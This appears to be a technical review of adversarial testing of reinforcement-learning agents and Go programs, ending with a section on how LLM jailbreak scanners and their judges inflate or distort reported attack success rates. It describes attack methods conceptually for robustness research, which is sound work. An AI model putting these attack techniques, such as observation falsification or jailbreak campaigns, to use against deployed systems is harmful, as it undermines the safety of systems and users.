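Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that an observation error affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision. For example, if a faulty thermometer reads 18.9 degrees in a room at 19.1, the boiler comes on. At 15 degrees the same error changes nothing, because the boiler would be on anyway. A change in the dynamics, such as an open window cooling the room, affects everything that follows, whatever the controller decides. A disturbed reward matters only during training, because a finished policy no longer uses the reward.

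The effect of a single mistake depends on the task. A room drifts back to its set temperature after the boiler runs a minute too long. A pole balanced on a cart is unstable, so any lean tends to grow. If an uncorrected lean grew by 10% at each step, an offset of 1 millimetre would become 12 centimetres after 50 steps. Some mistakes are permanent. An agent that misses the ball in Pong loses the point, however well it plays afterwards.

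### FGSM against Atari agents

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM, the one-step gradient attack on image classifiers, to agents that play Atari games. An attack on a classifier normally starts from the correct label, but nobody labels the correct action for each frame of a game. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained agent plays well, treated its preferred action as the correct one, and changed the image to make that action less likely.

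This didn't work directly on agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action and always picks the action with the highest estimate. A tiny change to the image usually leaves that choice the same, so the gradient is zero, as it was for the classifier that rounded its pixels. The solution was to convert the estimates into probabilities when computing the attack, while the agent still picked the action with the highest estimate.

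The tests covered four games and three training algorithms. In many cases, perturbations with an L-infinity budget of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. That budget is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame in that format would erase the attack. The attacker therefore has to change the values inside the computer, after the conversion from 8 bits. Anyone tampering with the scene in front of a camera would need a larger change.

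An attack with an L1 budget, which limits the total change to the input, lowered the agent's return most. The input is four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, so a budget averaging 0.001 per value is enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In Pong, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed.

Huang and colleagues also computed attacks on a substitute agent and used them on the target. These worked less well, especially when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered the return significantly in most games. Kos (2017) independently reported in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that very small changes fool a Pong agent. These agents are now of historical interest, but the method is still in use.

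### Three suites compared

RRLS, Robust-Gymnasium and RoAd-RL are open source and work with Gymnasium, the standard interface between an agent and its environment, but they test different things.

| | RRLS (2024) | Robust-Gymnasium (2025) | RoAd-RL (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6 simulated robots | over 60, including robot arms, safety tasks and teams of agents | a lunar lander and a motorway driver in its benchmark |
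| What it disturbs | dynamics, actions | observations, rewards, actions, dynamics | observations |
| How it chooses the disturbance | a grid of values, or a trained adversary | random noise, a shift in the physics or workspace, or any adversary the tester supplies | FGSM, PGD or JSMA |
| Defences | training methods | training methods | 7 filters applied to the observation |
| Main metric | worst and average return over the grid | usually return in the original environment | area under the curve of return against budget |

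Robust-Gymnasium has the widest coverage, but not every task supports every disturbance. Its published examples for dexterous hands and multi-agent teams cover observations, actions and rewards, but not dynamics. The suite can apply a disturbance at every step or only occasionally, and during both training and testing or during testing alone.

RoAd-RL is the only one of the three built around gradient attacks on observations. JSMA, its third attack, changes only the most influential observation values, two at a time by default. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) compares the library with RobustBench, Foolbox and other tools, but not with RRLS or Robust-Gymnasium.

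The field is still changing quickly. *RobustRLlib* (2026), another unified library and benchmark, appeared in October and already cites RoAd-RL. *ARB4WM* (2026) covers agents with a world model, a learned simulation of their surroundings. It argues that most earlier work shows that agents fail but doesn't explain which part of a world model is responsible.

### The worst case and the average in RRLS

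*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) tests a policy on many versions of the same robot. For the one-legged Hopper, the hardest setting varies ground friction, torso mass and thigh mass. The suite takes evenly spaced values from each range and runs several episodes for every combination. Ten values for each of the three would give 1,000 versions. The suite reports the average return and the return on the worst version, but it will miss a failure that occurs only between the tested values.

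Zouitine and colleagues compared five training methods on five of the robots, with ten random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that TD3, an ordinary algorithm trained on the standard robot, gets 0 and M2TD3, which trains against the worst values it can find, gets 1.

| Training method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
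| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation, which draws new masses and frictions at random for each training episode, performs best on average, while M2TD3 performs best in the worst case. RARL, which trains against an adversary, beats TD3 in the worst case but does worse than TD3 on average. Zouitine and colleagues cite RARL as an example of a robust method that may be of little practical use.

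They also warn that scores in many environments vary too much for firm conclusions. For example, M2TD3's worst-case score on the humanoid stand-up task was 1.0 ± 3.32.

A worst-case score also depends on the ranges tested, and some of these are hard to justify. The humanoid's torso normally has a mass of 8.32, but the test varies it from 0.1 to 16, and nobody is likely to build a robot whose torso has about 1% of its normal mass. In the published settings for Hopper, the torso's mass runs from 0.1 to 3.0, but its normal value is 3.53, so the test leaves out the standard robot. Very wide ranges are also a problem in training because, as Schott and colleagues explain, a policy that has to cope with every possible environment ends up choosing its actions at random.

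### A language model as the adversary

Gu and colleagues first tested PPO, a widely used training algorithm, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They added random noise to the agent's observations or its actions. The agent's return fell as the noise increased. It fell further when they added noise only after training, since an agent that trains with noise can learn to allow for it. In some of their other experiments, agents trained with a disturbance outperformed agents trained without one.

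A language model then served as the adversary against a PPO agent controlling a four-legged robot called Ant. The prompt explains the task and gives the model the robot's current state, the current and previous rewards, and a permitted range for the noise. If the reward has risen, the model should return a slightly altered state, which the agent receives as its observation.

Noise between 0.2 and 0.8 from the language model lowered the return more than uniform random noise from the same range. Attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500.

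This doesn't yet show that the language model tailored its changes to unbalancing a robot. Uniform noise from that range averages 0.5, so a model that output values near 0.8 would do more damage just because its changes were larger. The language model might also have exceeded the range, since the published example code passes its reply to the agent without checking the size of the change. A tester could check whether size explains the damage by recording the size of every change and then applying random changes of the same sizes. A comparison with PGD would show whether the language model is worth its cost, because PGD uses the policy's gradients and the language model works without them. Gu and colleagues typically used only three seeds for single-agent tests, so more runs would make the result more reliable.

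### RoAd-RL's benchmark

In RoAd-RL, an attack alters the observation from the environment, a defence tries to repair it, and the policy acts on the result.

The benchmark has six agents, three that land a spacecraft in LunarLander and three that drive in Highway. For each task, one agent was trained with DQN, one with PPO and one with SAC, an algorithm for continuous controls such as a throttle. Mohan and colleagues combine the agents with four attack settings, including no attack, and eight defence settings, including no defence, which makes 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. Each configuration ran for 600 episodes, with 40 episodes for each of three seeds at each of five budgets (0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05).

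The score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for the same agent with no attack and no defence. If $R(\varepsilon)$ is the average return at budget $\varepsilon$ and $R_0$ is the clean return, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\int_0^{0.05} R(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{0.05 \times R_0}$$

Suppose an agent has a clean return of 200, and its returns at the five budgets are 200, 190, 180, 120 and 40. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 6.15, compared with 10 for the clean agent, so the score is 0.615. The agent has lost 80% of its return at the largest budget, but you can't tell this from the score alone. The budgets are unevenly spaced, so the two largest determine 65% of the score.

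An average return can hide rare but severe failures. If 38 of 40 landings score 250 and two crashes score −300, the average is 222.5, the same as for an agent that scores 222.5 on every landing and never crashes. RoAd-RL can also calculate conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst few episodes, which is −300 for the worst 5% in this example. The published benchmark results give only the area score.

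Some of the main results, with the adversarial detector as the last defence, were:

| Agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN, PGD | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.979 |
| Highway, PPO, PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
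| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.170 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced the performance of the soft actor-critic (SAC) lander agent the most. Smoothing, which averages the last three observations, recovered about 40% of the lost performance. Averaging reduces the effect of a sudden change in one observation to a third of its original size.

Smoothing nearly halved the SAC agent's score on Highway, although the attacks alone had not lowered it. This is an exception to the claim in Mohan and colleagues' abstract that smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance". Smoothing averages old readings with new ones, so the agent reacts late, which may matter more for a car in traffic than for a lander.

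On LunarLander, the detector did far more damage than any attack. It replaces each unusual-looking observation with the last one that looked normal. DQN with the detector scored about −2 under all three attacks, so the detector must have caused nearly all of the damage. A descending lander's readings change constantly, and a detector that flags these changes as an attack would leave the agent flying on old data. Running the detector without an attack and counting the false alarms would test this explanation. Mohan and colleagues rightly conclude that a defence also needs testing on undisturbed agents, but their published table omits the results without an attack.

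### Four odd results

The PPO lander scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack with no defence. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the agent was weak to begin with and the small changes may have acted as helpful noise.

A small clean return may explain the PPO agent's strange scores, which fell to about −12 and −17 under two of the defences. If its clean return in the test had matched its best training average of 122.5, a score of −17 would mean an average return of about −2,000. The DQN lander's worst score corresponds to a return of roughly −550. If the defences lowered both agents' returns by about the same number of points, the PPO agent's clean return in the test was between 7 and 50. Its score of 1.47 would then be a gain of at most 24 points, in a game where a safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. Publishing the raw returns with their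 margins of error would settle the matter, and a better-trained PPO agent would make a more useful target.

Another agent, the PPO driver, scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence. Gradient masking can't fully explain this, because some defences add noise or round the observation, and neither needs a gradient.

If an agent's return doesn't change when its observations are perturbed, the agent may be ignoring them. RoAd-RL repeats the same episode seeds in every configuration, so a driving agent that always chose the same action would get the same return however distorted its view of the road. Such an agent would be perfectly robust to observation attacks and still dangerous. The other likely explanation for an unchanged return is a programming error that stops the altered observations from reaching the policy. A tester could distinguish the two by feeding random numbers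 directly into the policy. If the actions never change, the agent is ignoring its input; otherwise, the fault is probably in the test.

Against the DQN lander, the one-step FGSM attack lowered the score to 0.793, while the ten-step PGD attack lowered it only to 0.848. A one-step attack outperforming an iterative one is the first warning sign that Athalye and colleagues listed for attacks on classifiers. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step is enough to cross a sensitive boundary between two actions. That would explain why FGSM works, but not why PGD does worse.

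The step size is one possible cause. RoAd-RL's PGD takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it moves a value by the full budget only if all ten go in the same direction. If the gradient reverses for two of them, the value moves by 60% of the budget, whereas FGSM always moves it by the full amount.

The attack's objective could also be the problem, because a higher loss on the current action doesn't always mean a lower return. A tester can check this by comparing the loss each attack reaches on the same observations. If PGD reaches a lower loss than FGSM, its search is too weak and larger steps should help. If PGD reaches a higher loss but lowers the return less, the objective is the problem.

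**One defence is missing from the published table.** The table has seven defence settings, including no defence, but the total of 192 configurations requires eight. Seven settings would give 168 configurations and 100,800 episodes instead of the 115,200 reported. RoAd-RL has a seventh filter, NormalizeClip, that isn't in the table or the list of defences tested. Either Mohan and colleagues ran it and left out the results, or they counted a defence they didn't test. RoAd-RL saves its results in data files, so counting the configurations there would show which explanation is right.

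### What the scores leave out

The table appears to cover one trained agent for each algorithm and task. The three seeds vary the test episodes, and retraining the same algorithm could produce a more or less robust agent. Huang and colleagues trained five agents for each combination and tested up to three of the best. Without several agents per algorithm, a tester can't tell whether SAC is generally more vulnerable than DQN or only this SAC agent is.

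The two algorithms also faced different perturbation budgets. RoAd-RL uses the L-infinity norm for agents that choose from a list of actions and L2 for agents with continuous controls. LunarLander's observation has eight values, and changing each by 0.05 gives an L2 size of 0.14, nearly three times the SAC agent's budget. SAC's lower score under PGD is more striking given its smaller budget, but the two scores still aren't directly comparable.

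The same change also means different things for different values among the eight. A shift of 0.05 in the lander's angle is about 3 degrees. The same shift in a value that records whether a leg is touching the ground should be easy to spot, because that value is always 0 or 1.

RoAd-RL's scores for defended agents probably overstate their robustness. It gives its attacks access to the policy but not the defence, so PGD searches for changes that would fool an unprotected agent. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could shift three consecutive observations in the same direction, which would move the average by the full perturbation budget.

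All three of RoAd-RL's attacks also account for only the current step. A wrong action high above the surface may do the lander no harm, while the same mistake just before touchdown could destroy it. An attack designed to lower the return would therefore concentrate on the moments before touchdown. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such attack, in which a second network learns by reinforcement learning how to alter each observation.

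## What do learned opponents and adversarial simulators find?

A learned adversary is a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded when another agent, the victim, fails. Unlike PGD, it can therefore plan several steps ahead.

### Treating the victim as part of the environment

A tester can look for the weak spots of a table-tennis robot by training an opponent to play against it. If the robot's policy no longer changes, the robot is part of the opponent's surroundings, like the table and the net. The opponent plays shots and gets a reward of 1 whenever the robot misses. An ordinary training algorithm such as PPO can use this reward to train the opponent.

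In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state $s$ and on both players' actions, $a_\alpha$ for the adversary and $a_\nu$ for the victim. If the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, the adversary faces a one-player problem with the transition rule

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(s)$$

The tester has to run the victim but doesn't need its weights, so the attack is black-box. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Policies* that a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it.

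### Learning to falsify observations

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an adversary to this model and calls the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\hat{s}$, from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as all readings within a sensor's margin of error. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat{s}$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. For example, a car with a slightly wrong GPS position might steer into a wall.

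Let $V(s)$ be the return the agent can expect from state $s$ against the worst possible adversary. Then

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The adversary picks the false state that minimises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an adversary can make a delivery robot either bump a wall, which loses it 1 point now, or turn into a dead end, which loses it nothing now and 10 points at the next step. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the dead end counts as a loss of 9 points, so the adversary chooses it. An attack that minimised only the immediate reward would choose the bump.

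A computer can solve this equation exactly for a small problem. For simulated robots, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a neural network to approximate the worst adversary. They tested it on four robots trained with PPO and limited the L-infinity norm of each change. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes.

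| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

The earlier attack could stop a robot. The learned adversary made Ant and HalfCheetah run the wrong way, which is why their returns are negative. Ant kept over 90% of its return under random noise of the same size, so testing with noise alone would have made it look safe. The learned adversary wasn't always clearly stronger than the earlier attack, though. On a Hopper agent with robust training, the returns under the two attacks were 1,076 and 1,130, too close to separate with 50 episodes.

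Policies that don't use neural networks can also have this weakness. Zhang and colleagues computed an agent's best policy exactly in a small grid world, but an adversary that could shift the agent's reported position by one square still repeatedly sent it into a trap.

They also used the attack as a defence, by training the agent and the adversary in turn. The best version gave the agent a memory of earlier observations and penalised sharp changes in its actions. Under the strongest of six kinds of attack, Ant's return rose from −872 to 3,765, while its return without an attack fell slightly, to 5,359. For each setting, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness, so these results depend less on a lucky training run than RoAd-RL's do. The code for both papers is public.

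### Opponents that win by lying down

A pedestrian can step into the road but can't change individual pixels in a car's camera image. Gleave and colleagues therefore restricted the adversary to ordinary actions in an environment it shares with the victim, and called the result an adversarial policy.

The victims were simulated humanoid and four-legged robots that had learned two-player sports by self-play, against old versions of their opponents. The victims trained for at least 680 million time steps. An adversary trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

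In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, and an adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the adversarial blocker won, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the adversary 99% of the time, though it did much worse than before against the normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw. Unusual behavior alone didn't explain the wins, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

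The attack didn't work everywhere. In a sumo game where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary, but two others lost to it less often than to ordinary opponents. The attack also did much worse against four-legged robots, perhaps because they observe fewer of the opponent's joints (15 values instead of 24).

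Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first. It tripped the runner instead of confusing it, which suggests the retraining had fixed the original weakness. The code is public.

### The attacks on KataGo

The robots were well below human ability, so their failures might have reflected a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture a group of the other's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

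KataGo picks a move by exploring possible continuations, and "visits" measure how much it explores. Wang and colleagues could query its network but had no access to its weights or gradients. They call this gray-box access, though NIST uses the term differently.

The adversary started as a randomly initialized network and trained against early versions of KataGo, then later ones, then ones that searched more. When searching for its own moves, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, because predicting them with its own network would have prevented it from exploiting KataGo's mistakes.

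Training the first adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics card, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules, then passed too, which ended the game. This exploit is close to a quirk of the rules, and a simple ban on early passing stopped it completely.

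Attacking the patched program produced the cyclic adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14% of KataGo's training compute.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
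|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 (already superhuman) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%. But 10 million visits would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search isn't a practical defence.

The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by exploiting a specific blind spot. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people used the same method against several other Go programs. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. The attack code and many of the games are public.

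### Three defences in Go

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions, and the old adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against this defence and two others. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which attacker and victim took turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the convolutional design caused the blind spot.

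| Defended program | New adversary | Training cost, as a share of the victim's | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | cyclic, from the ninth round | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | cyclic, trained separately | 5% | 512 | 81% |
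| Vision transformer | cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift adversary used a new attack. It gets KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. Nearly all the other attacks were variations on the ring attack, and a person would find them about equally easy to stop.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games once the victim had 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues' introduction reports a 90% win rate for the ninth-round adversary without stating the amount of search; at 4,096 visits, the rate was 59%. Nine rounds of training also seem to have weakened the victim's ordinary play somewhat, since the undefended network it started from beat it in 66% of games.

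The compute figures in the table include the training of whatever adversary the new one started from. Training the transformer took only 563 GPU-days. Adapting the old cyclic adversary to beat it took about 409 GPU-days beyond that adversary's own training, or 73% of the transformer's compute. By the same subtraction, training the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took only 293 GPU-days beyond its predecessor, under 1% of what KataGo had used. An attacker who already has one working adversary can therefore train the next with little additional compute. Tseng and colleagues also recalculated the compute for the original attack as 10% of KataGo's training compute, not 14%.

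Like a failed PGD attack, a learned adversary that loses doesn't prove that the victim is robust. In the nine rounds, three victims looked strong against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the ninth adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

*Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, describes a related problem. An adversary whose reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed may stop improving, which leaves the victim robust only to a weak attack. The paper proposes giving the adversary a separate reward for making the robot fail in unsafe ways.

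### Searching for the likeliest accident

In driving and aviation, some accident is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into another lane too late for anyone to react. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

The learned adversary controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. The tester supplies a probability model for them. The reward is

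$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the miss distance (how close the run came to a failure), and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total favours likely sequences of disturbances. The miss distance gives partial credit for near misses.

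Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist in three steps. In one collision, the cyclist rides normally for two steps (probability 0.5 each) and then swerves violently (0.001), for a total probability of 0.00025. In another, the cyclist wobbles moderately at all three steps (0.1 each), for a total of 0.001. The log-probabilities of the steps sum to −8.3 for the swerve and −6.9 for the wobbles, so the search ranks the wobbles higher, as they are four times as likely.

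The bonus, $R_E$, has to be large enough for a collision to score higher than a safe overtaking. If $R_E$ were 0, a run in which the cyclist rode normally throughout and the car passed 2 metres away would total about −4.1. That is higher than the total for either collision, so the search would return the safe run. A bonus of 100 would prevent this.

The method can treat the simulator as a black box. At each step, the search sets the random seed, the number that determines the simulator's random choices. The simulator returns the probability of the disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred. Replaying the seeds reproduces the failure exactly.

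Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration. They searched encounters between two or three aircraft for near mid-air collisions and reported the results to the development team. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, to find encounters in which only the new system failed. A company could use the same comparison to check a software update.

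Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. It found more failures than the baseline methods, and those failures were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search used for aircraft, and did so with less computation. Open-source versions include Lee's original package for the Julia programming language, the Python-based AST Toolbox and POMDPStressTesting.jl, also in Julia.

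### Comparing driving algorithms in SafeBench

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure of one system. *SafeBench* (2022) describes an open platform that compares several driving algorithms in the same dangerous situations. One component generates scenarios by controlling pedestrians, other vehicles, the road layout and the traffic lights. A second component trains and runs the driving algorithms, and a third records what happens and calculates the scores.

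The platform's developers found a trade-off between driving well in ordinary traffic and driving well in the generated scenarios, so testing only in ordinary traffic would be a poor way to choose the safest algorithm.

### Would the failure happen outside the simulator?

The failures found in Go carry over to real use, because the program plays the same game there as in the test, and people have reproduced the attack on a public server. The robot results are less certain to carry over. Schott and colleagues describe the "reality gap", the drop in performance when an agent moves from a simulator to the real world. Failures found in a simulator may not occur in the real world either. Gleave's runner fell over in a physics simulator, but that experiment doesn't show whether a physical robot would.

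Lee and colleagues tested the actual ACAS X prototype software, so a wrong instruction to a pilot was a real output of that software, but the aircraft and the encounter were simulated. A tester who finds a failure in simulation can replay it in a second simulator with different physics and then, if it's safe, on a test track.

The accident also has to be plausible, which depends on the probability model. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. Suppose a pedestrian has a 10% chance of running at each of five steps. Under independence, the chance of running at all five is 0.00001. If somebody who starts running has a 90% chance of continuing at each later step, it is about 0.066, over 6,000 times higher. A search that assumes independence would rank this accident far too low. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* lists more realistic pedestrian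 and sensor models as future work, along with a stricter definition of failure. If any contact counted as a collision, for example, the results could include pedestrians who walk into a parked car.

Even with a perfect model, the probability of the most likely path to a crash doesn't measure the overall risk, because a thousand other paths, each fairly unlikely, could together be more dangerous.

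Some failures are little evidence of a flaw in the policy, because no policy could have avoided them. One way to check whether a failure was avoidable is to find another agent or system that avoided it in the same situation. The blindfolded runner shows that the normal runner could have won, and TCAS shows that a failure was avoidable when only ACAS X fails. Tseng and colleagues propose a human standard, under which a system falls short if an ordinarily skilled person could take over at some point and consistently do much better, without the benefit of hindsight. The Go programs fall short of this standard because amateurs can defend against the attacks almost every time.

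Driving is harder to judge because it depends on cooperation. Gleave and colleagues point out that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in such a setting, so they chose games with a winner and a loser. For example, a car that always stops for pedestrians is driving correctly, but a pedestrian could deliberately keep it waiting at a crossing for hours.

### Simulators in which the agent attacks a network

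CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, also contains a learning attacker, but its target is a simplified simulation of a computer network, with whatever defences the researcher adds. The attacker moves through the network by exploiting weaknesses and stolen passwords, and earns rewards for the machines it takes over. A high return means that the simulated network is easy to break into, but it doesn't show whether an AI system is robust. Testing the attacking agent itself would require a second adversary that, for example, planted fake passwords to mislead it.

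## How far can a reported attack success rate be trusted?

The 2024 comparison by Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu shows how much an attack success rate (ASR) can depend on the tool that measures it. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval on the same four models with about 5,000 prompts, and labelled 1,045 replies by hand to check the tools' judges.

### One model, four success rates

All four scanners included jailbreaks. The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts that each scanner's own judge counted as successful.

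| Scanner | Prompts | Command-R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |

On GPT-4o, garak reported an attack success rate of 55% and PyRIT reported 9%, because they sent different prompts and used different judges. The gap doesn't show which tool has better tests or how well GPT-4o resists attacks. The models and tool versions are long out of date, but the same problem can arise with any set of tools.

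The gap therefore doesn't make garak the better tool. A scanner's success rate can rise because it drops prompts that rarely work or uses a more lenient judge. Brokman and colleagues treated a high rate as a sign of good attacks, but each scanner scored its own attacks. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, which they counted separately, had a 45% success rate on GPT-4o, though from only 20 prompts.

The models' ranking also depends on the tool. Command-R looks like the weakest of the four models under garak, but about as resistant as GPT-4o under PyRIT. GPT-4o ranks first under Giskard, and Llama 3 ranks first under the other three tools.

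Judge error probably explains only part of the gap on GPT-4o. Brokman and colleagues give margins of error of about 17 points for garak's rate and 9 for PyRIT's, so the closest the two rates could be within those margins is 38% and 18%. Their largest margin, 26 points, was for a different group of garak's attacks, and they equate it with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

The hand-labelled replies included only clear successes and clear failures, so the judges probably did worse on the full set. Some of the margins are also too small to believe. For garak's gradient-based attacks, they are 0.2 points or less, based on 60 labelled prompts, but a judge that made no mistakes on 60 replies could still have a true error rate of up to about 5%.

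### How judges go wrong

Judges that search for keywords ignore context. In one of Brokman's examples, a target replied that it was willing to write unethical content. The judge counted "unethical" as a sign of refusal and recorded a failed attack. Another judge searched for a name followed by a colon and missed a successful attack because the target had left out the colon.

Judges based on language models can take context into account, but they sometimes misapply their instructions. One target responded to a question with a refusal and then a full answer. The judge identified the harmful part but treated any refusal as a failed attack. In Giskard, the model that writes requirements made up a rule that the assistant must offer users a way to report problems. The judge then marked a good refusal as a failure because it didn't offer one.

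Some judges often mislabel the results of attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six judges with the majority verdict of three experts. A keyword judge counted 23% of the failed attacks as successful, and a small trained classifier missed 74% of the successful ones.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) reports F1 scores for three language models used as judges on 279 conversations labelled by two people. GPT-OSS-20B scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen3-8B 62%. OpenRT used GPT-4o-mini as its judge and REPRO used Qwen3-8B. Both gave their judges different instructions and replies from those in *ATTCK-R*, so the scores don't transfer directly, but these scores are a reason to be cautious about OpenRT's and REPRO's results.

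The reported rate also depends on the threshold for success. According to *TRAP* (2026), the original judges for PAIR and TAP count only the highest rating as a success, and a verdict that the program can't read gets the lowest rating. A formatting mistake by the judge therefore counts as a failed attack.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested four widely used judges on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, three of the judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

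These cases were difficult because, to save labour, people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so accuracy over a whole test would be higher. But an attack success rate counts the flagged replies, and people rated only 1,437 of those 6,642 (22%) as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, which is the share of harmless replies.) The 22% depends on the mix of attacks, so it may not apply to other tests.

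Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found goals on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. One judge was right on only 17% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong.

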